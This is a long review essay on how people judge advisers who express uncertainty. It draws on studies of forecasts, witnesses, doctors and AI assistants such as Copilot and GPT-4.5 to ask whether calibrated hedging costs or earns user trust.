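The single temperature doesn't distinguish these nights. Neither does "I'm not sure, but the low should be 34°F", unless the forecaster says it only on changeable nights. The probability is useful even though freezing is unlikely on both nights, because the best decision depends on the consequences of each choice as well as on what will probably happen.

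LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggested in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that people might also trust forecasts with a range more because the actual weather often falls inside it. If the temperature drops to 31°F, a forecast of 34°F looks wrong, but a forecast of 30°F to 38°F does not. Participants in the salting task lost money when they left a road unsalted and it froze, so they had some chance to notice whether a forecast had been right.

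Users of AI assistants sometimes face similar decisions, such as whether to pay for a professional opinion or spend ten minutes checking a source. Someone who asks out of curiosity gets less from a probability because they have no such decision to make. Some people who face a decision may still struggle to use the number. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) describes it as unclear whether everyone can benefit equally from probabilistic forecasts.

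### Unsure experts and unsure amateurs

Some research suggests that expressing doubt, even without explaining it, can help an adviser who is already seen as an expert. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) gave people persuasive messages, such as restaurant reviews, from sources with more or less expertise. Across three experiments, expressing uncertainty made experts more persuasive, while non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain.

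Karmarkar and Tormala explain this by surprise. People expect a food critic to be sure and an amateur to be less so. When a source breaks that expectation, readers become more interested and pay closer attention to the message, which can then persuade them. If this is right, the surprise helps only if the message gives good reasons.

The benefit of saying "I'm not sure" therefore doesn't extend to a source that people don't already see as expert. But an unknown adviser can probably give a numerical probability without losing approval. Gaertig and Simmons's baseball advisers were strangers who changed with every question, and people still rated their probabilities at least as highly as predictions stated without uncertainty.

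Whether an AI assistant counts as an expert depends on the user and the subject. Someone who sees it as an expert may be intrigued when it admits doubt, while someone who already suspects it of making things up may take the admission as confirmation. The surprise also fades with repetition. A critic who is unsure about one restaurant stands out, but users soon come to expect doubt from an assistant that hedges every day.

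### What this predicts for AI assistants

If this view is right, an AI assistant should lose little approval when it gives a percentage, a range or a reason for its doubt, and more when it says only "I'm not sure". Any drop should mainly affect users' opinion of the answer rather than of the assistant. Impersonal hedges should also do better than first-person ones, because they attribute the doubt to the question, and most users should accept percentages beside answers.

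The prediction about reasons is the least secure, because the experiments on sport, news and weather tested only numbers and short caveats. A reason could limit the doubt, as a range does. In the spironolactone example, an assistant could explain that doctors prescribe the drug for acne but that it had found no FDA approval for that use. The user would then know which part of the answer was sound and what to check. "There is a 60% chance that the FDA has approved it" is more precise but sounds odd, because approval is a matter of record. The facts that van der Bles and colleagues used were different, because nobody has an exact count of India's tigers or Britain's unemployed.

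Their ranges also came from official statistics, and Gaertig and Simmons took probabilities from betting markets, but a language model's stated confidence is usually too high. Confidence intervals made people more willing to follow poor estimates as well as good ones, so users might approve of an assistant's percentages just as much when those percentages were wrong, at least until they had seen enough of its mistakes.

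## Whether calibrated advisers win once errors come to light

Those who think calibrated advisers win in the end expect people to compare an adviser's mistakes with how sure the adviser sounded. A confident adviser should then lose more approval after a mistake than a cautious one.

### Witnesses who made a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this with imaginary court cases. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure about the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, claiming the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

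Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was a mistake. An uncertain prosecution witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none.

In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but favored the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. A difference in accuracy can't explain the reversal, since both witnesses had made a mistake. The mistakes weren't about the accident, so a confident error on one subject can apparently damage an adviser's credibility on another. Someone who catches a chatbot confidently giving the wrong oven temperature might start to doubt what it says about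 medicines.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), the journal article on these experiments, attributes the results to people's inferences about how well a witness's confidence matches the facts. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident. They argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only while they lack other information. Once they have more, they judge whether the speaker's confidence was justified.

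An invented example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose 80% of speakers are careful and the rest bluff. Careful speakers are right 95% of the time when they say "I'm sure", but bluffers are right only 60% of the time when they say it. Both groups hedge equally often, and their hedged claims are right 60% of the time.

| What the speaker has done | Chance the speaker is careful | Chance the next "I'm sure" is right |
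|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 88% |
| Been wrong after saying "I'm sure" | 33% | 72% |
| Been wrong after hedging | 80% | 88% |

A given bluffer is eight times as likely as a given careful speaker to make a confident mistake (40% against 5%), so such a mistake is strong evidence that the speaker is a bluffer. A hedged mistake isn't evidence either way, because both are equally likely to make one. The example leaves out one risk of hedging, that listeners may suspect a speaker who hedges often of knowing less.

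Judging a speaker's calibration takes some effort, because the listener has to remember how sure the speaker was about each claim and whether it was true. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments on how adults and children aged five and six judge an informant's credibility. Both groups used the informant's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults used calibration.

### When checking has a price

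In the witness experiments, people read about the relevant mistake in a few lines of text. Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. More accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100. Each fictional adviser was about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and was either right or wrong about five photographs in a row.

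In the first study, all 184 participants learned the correct weight after each of those five photographs. In the second, some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The table shows average credibility ratings (higher is better), which combine items such as trust, liking and competence.

| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
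| Right, 30% confident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 2.84 | 2.98 |

When both were wrong, cautious advisers scored about 0.6 points higher than confident ones. Cautious advisers who were right scored 0.33 points lower than confident ones in the first study, but the gap in the second was small enough to be due to chance. Whether caution raises an adviser's overall score therefore depends partly on how often the adviser is wrong.

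The heavy penalty for confident errors makes sense. If advisers are right as often as they claim and their guesses are independent, one who claims 30% accuracy will get five in a row wrong about one time in six, compared with about one time in three million for one who claims 95%.

Confidence had less effect on what participants did. Sah and colleagues measured influence as how far a participant moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between the two. When feedback was free, accurate advisers had more influence, but their confidence made no significant difference. A confidently wrong adviser was less credible than a cautiously wrong one, but not significantly less influential. In the first study, participants whose adviser had been wrong still moved 54% of the way towards the advice, perhaps because they knew the adviser had seen a full-body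 photograph.

Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a cautious one's. Other participants could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Only 44% ever bought it. Those who never did moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards cautious ones, while confidence made no difference among those who paid. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback, the two groups may have differed to begin with. But those who didn't buy it also rated their advisers as less credible, so they followed confident advice without thinking highly of its source.

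Participants with a cautious adviser were more likely to buy feedback at least once (53%) than those with a confident one (35%). This extra checking could hurt cautious advisers, because a cautious AI assistant might make fewer serious errors than a confident one and still appear to make more. Checking can also help it, since participants who paid for feedback and found their adviser accurate gave high ratings.

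These results don't explain why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident financial adviser even after seeing the outcomes. One explanation from Sah and colleagues is that the two advisers always agreed on which direction each stock would move, and the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more confident. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. For each of those 18, a forecast of 80% looked closer to the truth than one of 65%, so someone judging one stock at a time would have seen the overconfident adviser do better three times out of four.

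Users of an accurate AI assistant are in much the same position. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, a confident tone looks justified in 19 answers out of 20, and a hedge in any of those 19 may look unnecessary.

### Confidence shown by manner

Witnesses and weight guessers stated how sure they were, but people also convey confidence by posture and tone of voice, which may protect them when they fail. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose one of two men as a partner for guessing emotions from photographs of faces. The partner's score would affect their chance of winning $50.

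Some participants read statements from the candidates. The confident man wrote that he had performed better than the vast majority in a practice round, while the cautious one wrote that he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched short videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both men had scored below average. The researchers repeated the experiment with 201 people, using an age-guessing task.

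| How the candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident man before seeing the scores | Chose him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Manner on video | 69% | 67% |
| Written statement, repeat experiment | 59% | 36% |
| Manner on video, repeat experiment | 69% | 66% |

The written boast backfired, but the candidate with the confident manner kept almost all of his lead. His ratings fell after the poor score, but so did the cautious man's. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. A man who sits back and speaks firmly hasn't claimed that he will do well at anything in particular, so nobody can prove him wrong. In line with this, they found in later experiments that a confident manner did become a liability when it was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false.

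A chatbot's fluent answer is partly like the boast and partly like the posture. Complete sentences, precise figures and a tidy layout can make an answer seem reliable even if it includes no estimate of how likely it is to be right. Someone who learns that spironolactone is not FDA-approved for acne can show that Copilot's flat "yes" was false, but can't point to a claim of certainty. A general notice that the assistant may make mistakes strengthens the defence that it never claimed to be certain.

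If a flat answer does protect the assistant in this way, a mistake will hurt its reputation less than if it had said "I'm 95% sure". A developer who wanted to protect that reputation would then have reason to avoid explicit claims of certainty as well as hedges. However, the men in the videos said nothing about the task, whereas users can check a "yes". Many users may hear it as a claim to know, and judge a mistake accordingly. The video results show that people can avoid punishment for confidence they don't put into words, but they don't establish that an assistant can avoid it by giving flat answers in text.

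### AI assistants with a bad record

An error can damage an assistant's reputation only if users learn from it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

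In the first two experiments, which had 123 and 128 participants after exclusions, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant on a question the participant had been unsure about. Only participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

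| Assistant's record | Participants learned the answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 95% | 90% |
| Right twice | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong four times | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, it was less persuasive but still persuaded 61% of participants. Participants were so unsure of their original answers that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the assistant's remaining influence was smaller than 61% suggests, though still statistically significant.

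A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it. Among students who discussed the questions with the assistant and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not significant.

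The assistant was also more persuasive when it argued for its answer. Averaged over all the conditions, 42% of students who had a conversation with it adopted the false answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a message naming that answer as correct. Even when feedback showed that the assistant had a consistently bad record, 21% adopted the false answer after a conversation and 6% after the message alone. A fluent explanation may therefore partly make up for a poor record.

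As in the weight-guessing studies, participants' opinions of the assistant did not match their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. In the second, participants without feedback estimated that the bad assistant made more mistakes than the good one, but they followed both equally. They had also resisted false answers more than true ones in the early conversations, when they felt sure about the questions. They apparently noticed problems with particular answers without becoming more sceptical of the assistant.

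Trust in the assistant was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. In the last conversation, 90% adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in AI as they see errors, and gain little from seeing successes. A calibrated assistant may therefore have to outperform its rivals by losing less trust than they do.

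These experiments varied how often the assistant was right but not how sure it sounded. They show that feedback makes people less willing to follow an inaccurate assistant, but they don't show whether hedging would have reduced this effect. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers and had only five conversations in a single session. A real assistant is right far more often than one told to argue for false answers, which makes its errors harder to detect, though real users may care more about the answers.

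### Whether everyday use meets the conditions

A calibrated assistant should win users from an overconfident one when people notice the overconfident assistant's errors, trace them to it, remember how sure it sounded and have a better alternative. In everyday use, these conditions hold only some of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, and that feedback may arrive late, have several possible causes or never come.

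| Request | How the user might discover an error | Is the assistant clearly to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that crashes | The program still crashes | Usually |
| Say when the last train leaves | The train has gone | Often, unless the timetable changed |
| Improve a job application | A rejection arrives weeks later | Rarely, since employers reject people for many reasons |
| Explain the cause of an old war | Probably never | No |

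Programming is the most favourable case for calibrated advisers, because many mistakes show up within minutes and the user can often see which suggestion caused them. But a program can run despite a hidden error. Errors in historical and medical answers are harder to discover, though a user may learn the truth by asking a doctor or checking a reliable source. Users who rely on their own knowledge instead may miss errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

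People can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the correct answers, but the cues they use may count against advisers who express uncertainty. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice as an estimate with a range. Participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, possibly because very wide ranges suggested a lack of knowledge. In another experiment, by Pescetelli and Yeung, people judged an adviser partly by whether the adviser confidently agreed with them. An assistant that hedged when it agreed with the user would gain less from that agreement, even if its doubt was justified.

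The experiments are an even weaker guide to what chatbot users will remember. Participants saw their adviser's errors within minutes of each other, whereas a chatbot's known errors may be weeks apart and mixed with hundreds of answers that the user never checked. To give an assistant credit for calibration, the user must also remember when it hedged. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that memory may favour the confident adviser. But users are most likely to remember a confident mistake that cost them money or embarrassed them, and that may be enough to damage an assistant's reputation even if they don't keep count of its errors.

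Users can easily find other capable assistants, but comparing them is harder. In the second witness experiment, people saw both witnesses make a mistake and knew how sure each had been. Someone who catches one assistant in a confident error doesn't learn whether another would have hedged unless they ask it the same question. They may conclude that all chatbots are unreliable and keep using the same one. Professional users who test several assistants on questions with known answers are much better able to reward the calibrated one.

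## How patients and clients react when experts admit uncertainty

Like chatbot users, patients often know too little to check the answers they get, and their doctors are often unsure too. Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of 19 studies, cite research suggesting that a third of symptoms may never be explained. Doctors who admit uncertainty may worry patients or lose their confidence, but hiding it may leave patients unprepared if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

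### Doctors on video

In 1986, Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues showed each of 304 patients waiting for appointments at a hospital clinic in Rochester, New York, one of five videos, chosen at random (*Does physician uncertainty affect patient satisfaction?*, 1988). In each video, a woman with a heart murmur asks a doctor whether she needs antibiotics before dental work. The doctor always names the heart defect and ends by prescribing antibiotics, so any doubt concerns only the treatment. The videos last about seven minutes and are identical except for one minute.

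Viewers rated the doctor on 19 items, including whether they would follow his instructions and see him again. The table shows the average of these items and a separate rating of how unsure he seemed, both on seven-point scales.

| What the doctor did before prescribing | Satisfaction | How unsure he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Left the room for a minute without explanation | 5.2 | 2.7 |
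| Admitted doubt and left it unresolved | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Admitted doubt, then checked a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Admitted doubt, then checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The doctor scored 0.6 points lower, about two thirds of a standard deviation, when he consulted a textbook, even though it answered his question and he then prescribed with certainty. He scored no better than when he told the patient she had "nothing to lose" by taking the drug. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the textbook drew attention to his ignorance. When he consulted a computer, his score fell by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Viewers who expected doctors to know everything were particularly pleased by the computer and displeased by the textbook, perhaps because a computer in a 1986 consulting room looked like advanced equipment.

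Viewers rated the doctor who left the room as highly as the doctor who never hesitated, but they didn't know he could have been looking up the answer. Similarly, an AI assistant might not lose users' approval just by searching the web before answering, as long as it doesn't first say it is unsure.

Viewers' judgments of how unsure the doctor seemed explained 22% of the variation in their satisfaction, while which video they saw explained 7%. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of uncertainty, because viewers who disliked the doctor for other reasons may also have judged him less sure. Johnson and colleagues still argue that doctors should admit uncertainty, and suggest, without having tested it, that a calm and caring manner might prevent the loss of satisfaction.

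### "I'm not sure" or a list of diseases

Two later studies compared ways of expressing doubt. Ogden and colleagues (2002) asked 550 patients and 66 general practitioners in south-east England how 14 things a doctor might say or do would affect a patient's confidence. In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer and colleagues (2018) had 71 parents in a large US city each read one of three versions of a consultation about three weeks of abdominal pain. The wordings for the parents' study come from The Medical Republic's article *The right way to say you're not sure*.

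| What the doctor says or does | Who judged it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure which disease this is" | Parents | Less trust, lower perceived competence and less intention to follow instructions than with either wording below |
| "It could be this disease or that disease" | Parents | Better than "I'm not sure" |
| "It is most likely this disease" | Parents | Better than "I'm not sure" |
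| "Let's see what happens" | Practice patients | Harms confidence |
| Asks a nurse for advice | Practice patients | Harms confidence |
| Uses a book or computer | Practice patients | Harmless or even helpful |

A doctor who lists two possible diseases admits to not having a diagnosis, as does one who says "I'm not sure". But the list also shows that the doctor knows what could cause the pain, and it gives the parent something to ask about. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar pattern in sports advice. The study of parents had only about 24 participants per version, so it could detect only fairly large differences and can't establish that the two better wordings work equally well.

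The practice patients' tolerance of doctors using books seems to contradict the findings from the textbook video. One possible reason is that the doctor in the video said he was unsure before using the book, whereas Ogden and colleagues asked only about using a book. Another is that people are poor judges of their own reactions. The review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* criticises the survey because patients had to guess how each expression would affect them.

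"Let's see what happens" did badly with patients, though it is often reasonable medical advice because most symptoms in primary care clear up within three months. The phrase doesn't include what doctors call safety-netting, which is telling the patient what to watch for and when to come back.

According to Dahm and colleagues, patients in the survey judged explicit statements such as "I don't know" more harshly than the doctors did. Older patients who had more experience with their doctor were more tolerant.

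### Viewers who saw both doctors

Doctors who admit uncertainty fared better in a more recent experiment. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged uncertainty about the diagnosis in only one video. An estimated 64% of people would prefer the doctor who acknowledged it (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%).

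That doctor also caused more worry, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. His ratings for satisfaction, trust and competence were 0.17 to 0.35 points higher, but these differences could be due to chance. A large loss of satisfaction is unlikely, since the 99% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.35 points to a rise of 0.78.

The preferred doctor expressed more doubt but also gave more information, such as which serious diseases he had considered and why they were unlikely. Participants' most common reason for preferring him was that they wanted to be better informed, so they may have tolerated the doubt for the sake of the detail. Seeing both videos also let them notice what the other doctor had left out, which a patient who sees only one doctor can't do. More than three quarters of the participants had a university or college education, so they may have wanted more detail than most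 patients do.

Participants often gave opposite reasons for their choices. One thought words such as "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor seem more honest, while another took the offer of a further test as a lack of confidence. Some worried more when the doctor mentioned cancer, and others worried more when he didn't, because they couldn't tell whether he had considered it. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about how well they tolerate uncertainty in general didn't predict which doctor they preferred. A developer who wanted an AI to hedge only for users who like it would need a better way to identify them than this kind of questionnaire.

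### Doctors with their own patients

Studies of real consultations have found less harm, and sometimes higher satisfaction. Gordon and colleagues (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, recorded 43 doctors seeing 216 of their regular patients at a university-affiliated clinic. The doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of the visits, and patients who heard more of it tended to be more satisfied.

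But these doctors also made more positive remarks, gave more information and did more to involve patients in decisions. Once the researchers accounted for this, expressing uncertainty no longer predicted satisfaction. Such a pattern can arise even when admitting doubt lowers every doctor's ratings. Suppose, for example, that warm doctors admit doubt in 80 of 100 visits and curt doctors in 20 of 100, and that patients rate each visit out of 10.

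| Doctors | Rating when they admit doubt | Rating when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 8.0 (80 visits) | 8.3 (20 visits) |
| Curt | 6.0 (20 visits) | 6.3 (80 visits) |
| All visits | 7.6 | 6.7 |

Admitting doubt lowers ratings by 0.3 points for both warm and curt doctors. Visits with doubt still average 0.9 points higher than visits without it, because warm doctors conducted most of them. Someone who saw only the bottom row might advise curt doctors to say "I don't know" more often, which would lower their ratings.

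Statistical adjustment can also hide a real benefit of admitting uncertainty. If saying "I'm not sure what this is" leads a doctor to explain the possibilities, adjusting for the explanation removes some of the admission's effect. The recordings don't show whether a doctor explained more because of the doubt or would have explained everything anyway.

Doctors also express more uncertainty to some patients than to others. In Gordon and colleagues' study, those patients had more education, wanted more information and asked more questions. In Meyer and colleagues' *Pediatric clinician perspectives on communicating diagnostic uncertainty* (2019), 20 clinicians in Texas described adjusting how much uncertainty they shared to suit the parents. If doctors mostly admit uncertainty to people likely to welcome it, recordings of their visits make patients in general look more tolerant of it than they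 are.

A 2007 study by Epstein and colleagues partly avoids this problem. The researchers recorded 100 doctors with actors playing patients, and surveyed 4,746 real patients about their doctors. Doctors who said things like "I don't know" to the actors did not get lower ratings for trust or knowledge. The actors gave all the doctors similar problems, so doctors could not save such admissions for unusually receptive patients. But the survey measured patients' general opinion of their doctor, which a single remark may hardly affect.

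How much a doctor talks can also distort the comparison. Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009) studied 147 recordings of medical students with actors, and had 244 people watch some of them and rate the students. Female students expressed uncertainty more often than male students, but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of statements they made. A student who says more has more chances to express doubt and to make a good impression, so a raw count of hedges partly reflects how much the student talked.

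Reactions to uncertainty may also depend on who expresses it. Dahm and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Cousin and colleagues, which combined written scenarios with recordings of Swiss doctors. Expressing uncertainty was associated with lower satisfaction only when the doctor was female and the patient was male. The effect of admitting uncertainty may therefore depend on what listeners already expect of the speaker.

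The remaining difference between the two kinds of study is the participants' relationship with the doctor. People who watched or read about a doctor were judging a stranger after a few minutes, with almost nothing else to go on. Gordon and colleagues' patients already knew their doctors, so one admission of doubt was a small part of what they knew about them. These patients also had health problems of their own, and might have cared more about finding out what was wrong than about judging the doctor.

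### What the reviews can settle

Dahm and colleagues found mixed reactions to explicit and implicit expressions of uncertainty across the 19 studies they reviewed. Patients mostly responded well when doctors listened, showed empathy, explained their reasoning or made a plan. The studies were too varied to combine into a single estimate, and those that analysed recorded conversations in the most detail generally scored lowest on quality.

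Some of the favourable evidence is also indirect. The review lists a finding that honest, explicit admissions of uncertainty led to more trust, but this comes from Meyer and colleagues, who interviewed clinicians, not parents. Doctors may be right that honesty builds trust, though the survey of patients in England found that doctors underestimated the damage done by admitting uncertainty.

None of the 19 studies in the review described how leaving out uncertainty affected patients' experience of care. In Bhise and colleagues' experiment, for example, all the parents read about a doctor who was unsure of the diagnosis. Their answers help a doctor choose how to admit doubt but don't show what the doctor would gain by hiding it. Johnson and colleagues did include a doctor who expressed no doubt, but they studied uncertainty about treatment, which the review didn't cover.

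The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that a stranger who says only "I don't know" will lose approval, but no reason to expect the same of a doctor who names the possibilities and explains what will happen next. The claim that admitting uncertainty raises satisfaction is much weaker, because the main finding behind it disappeared when Gordon and colleagues accounted for the doctors' other behaviour.

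### Putting a doctor beside an AI

The most direct comparison would have a doctor and an AI give the same diagnosis, with and without the same expression of doubt. Recent experiments have been similar but varied other factors. Guo (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, compared a human doctor, an AI and an AI with human involvement, each giving a diagnosis with or without an explanation. Participants trusted the doctor more, and explanations helped both the doctor and the AI. This suggests that an AI can benefit from giving reasons, but explaining a firm diagnosis is different from admitting doubt.

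In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people judged health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The source had a statistically clear but small effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should follow it. Professional standing may therefore matter less than developers fear when the advice is the same. Neither experiment shows whether an AI that admits doubt would lose more credibility than a nurse who did.

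Acknowledging risk doesn't by itself make financial advice seem safe. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They thought the AI advice acknowledged risks and uncertainties slightly better than advice from an online community (by 0.17 standard deviations), but was also more likely to mislead someone who knew little about finance (by 0.26). Participants only rated the advice and didn't have to choose or pay an adviser.

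*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports how 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description mentioned no AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI only for administration, and 3.16 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis. The gap between the two uses of AI was small enough to be due to chance. Since even administrative use lowered willingness, people seem to have disliked the AI itself, at least in part. The lower rating for diagnosis therefore may not mean that patients took the AI, like a textbook, as a sign that the doctor doesn't know.

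Disagreement between a doctor and an AI creates doubt even when neither has expressed any. Penn State describes an experiment in which a chatbot played a human doctor who consulted an AI for a second opinion during a mental health consultation. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw medicine as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. A patient who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot at home may react similarly. If the chatbot disagrees with the doctor, a hedge could soften the conflict by making clear that both opinions might be wrong.

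### What an assistant can borrow from a doctor

Offering a next step is the easiest practice for an AI assistant to copy. If it was unsure about spironolactone, it could direct the user to the FDA's list of approved uses, which would quickly settle the question. For a headache, it could name the symptoms that call for urgent care and suggest when to see a doctor about the rest. "I'm not sure, please consult a professional" is less helpful, because the advice is the same for every problem and leaves out what the professional should check.

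Explaining who is responsible may also help. *Patient-Centred Communication About AI-Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a 2026 trial with surgical patients, tested a structured explanation that AI information could be uncertain and that clinicians would interpret it for each patient. Patients who received it trusted the clinical team more than those who had a supportive conversation instead. The effects were implausibly large for a communication exercise (2.5 standard deviations for uncertainty about AI), so the trial needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The reassurance also depended on a human clinician being available to take over, and consumer chatbots usually have no one who can.

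Patients can also hear a doctor hesitate or see them look away, and Dahm and colleagues count hesitation among the ways doctors convey doubt. A chatbot that replies in text can convey doubt only through its wording, and mild wording may not be enough. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated chatbots as confident even when a reply began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." A chatbot that says "probably" the way a doctor does might keep users' approval only because they missed the doubt, in which case the hedge wouldn't help them decide.

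The tolerance that patients show a doctor they have known for years is less likely to extend to an AI assistant. A family doctor has examined the patient, remembers the last illness and will probably be there next month if the diagnosis is wrong. New users have no such history with an assistant, and they can also switch to a different one most easily. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may forgive an admission of doubt more readily than a new user would, but the consultation studies can't confirm this.

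## Experiments on hedged wording in AI answers

The consultation studies rarely test wording alone, because a doctor who admits doubt usually does something else as well, such as opening a textbook or explaining the options. Researchers can isolate the wording in an AI's written answer by changing only the opening phrase.

### Medical answers from an AI that was often wrong

Kim and colleagues did this with the Copilot answers described earlier. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk in September 2023 and kept 404 after excluding 252 under rules set in advance. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer and that a quick search wouldn't settle. Participants could use any source.

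One group of 114 people had no AI. The others saw Copilot's answers, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. Of these, 104 people saw only confident answers, 92 saw first-person hedges on a random half of the answers, and 94 saw impersonal hedges on a random half.

| Measure | No AI | Confident answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
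| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Trust intention (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Trust belief (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |

First-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on every measure except trust belief. Trust intention fell by about a third of a standard deviation, a noticeable but moderate drop. One participant in this group called the system "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it.

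Answers with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from confident answers on any measure, including accuracy. Trust intention was significantly higher with impersonal hedges than with first-person ones. Accuracy was 67.9% with impersonal hedges and 72.8% with first-person ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer worried about approval might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

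Only five of the 186 participants who had seen hedges took them as an instruction to check the answer. More than half (102) thought that the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or to make the system appear more human.

### General caution or better-aimed trust

The hedges were placed at random, so they couldn't show users which answers were wrong, but they may still have prompted people to check the hedged answers. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web more often after a hedged answer (34.1%) than after an unhedged one (23.0%).

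But this extra searching doesn't explain most of the gain in accuracy. People in that group got 75.7% of questions right when the AI's answer was hedged and 73.6% when it wasn't, a difference that was not significant. People who saw only confident answers got 63.9% right. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even on answers without a hedge, which suggests that people became more careful with the system as a whole.

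An exploratory breakdown is consistent with this finding. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Confident answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
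| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Even when wrong answers carried no hedge, people in the first-person group resisted them better than people who had seen only confident answers (43.6% against 33.0%), but people in the impersonal group did not (32.8%). Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to, including right ones, on which people's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1%.

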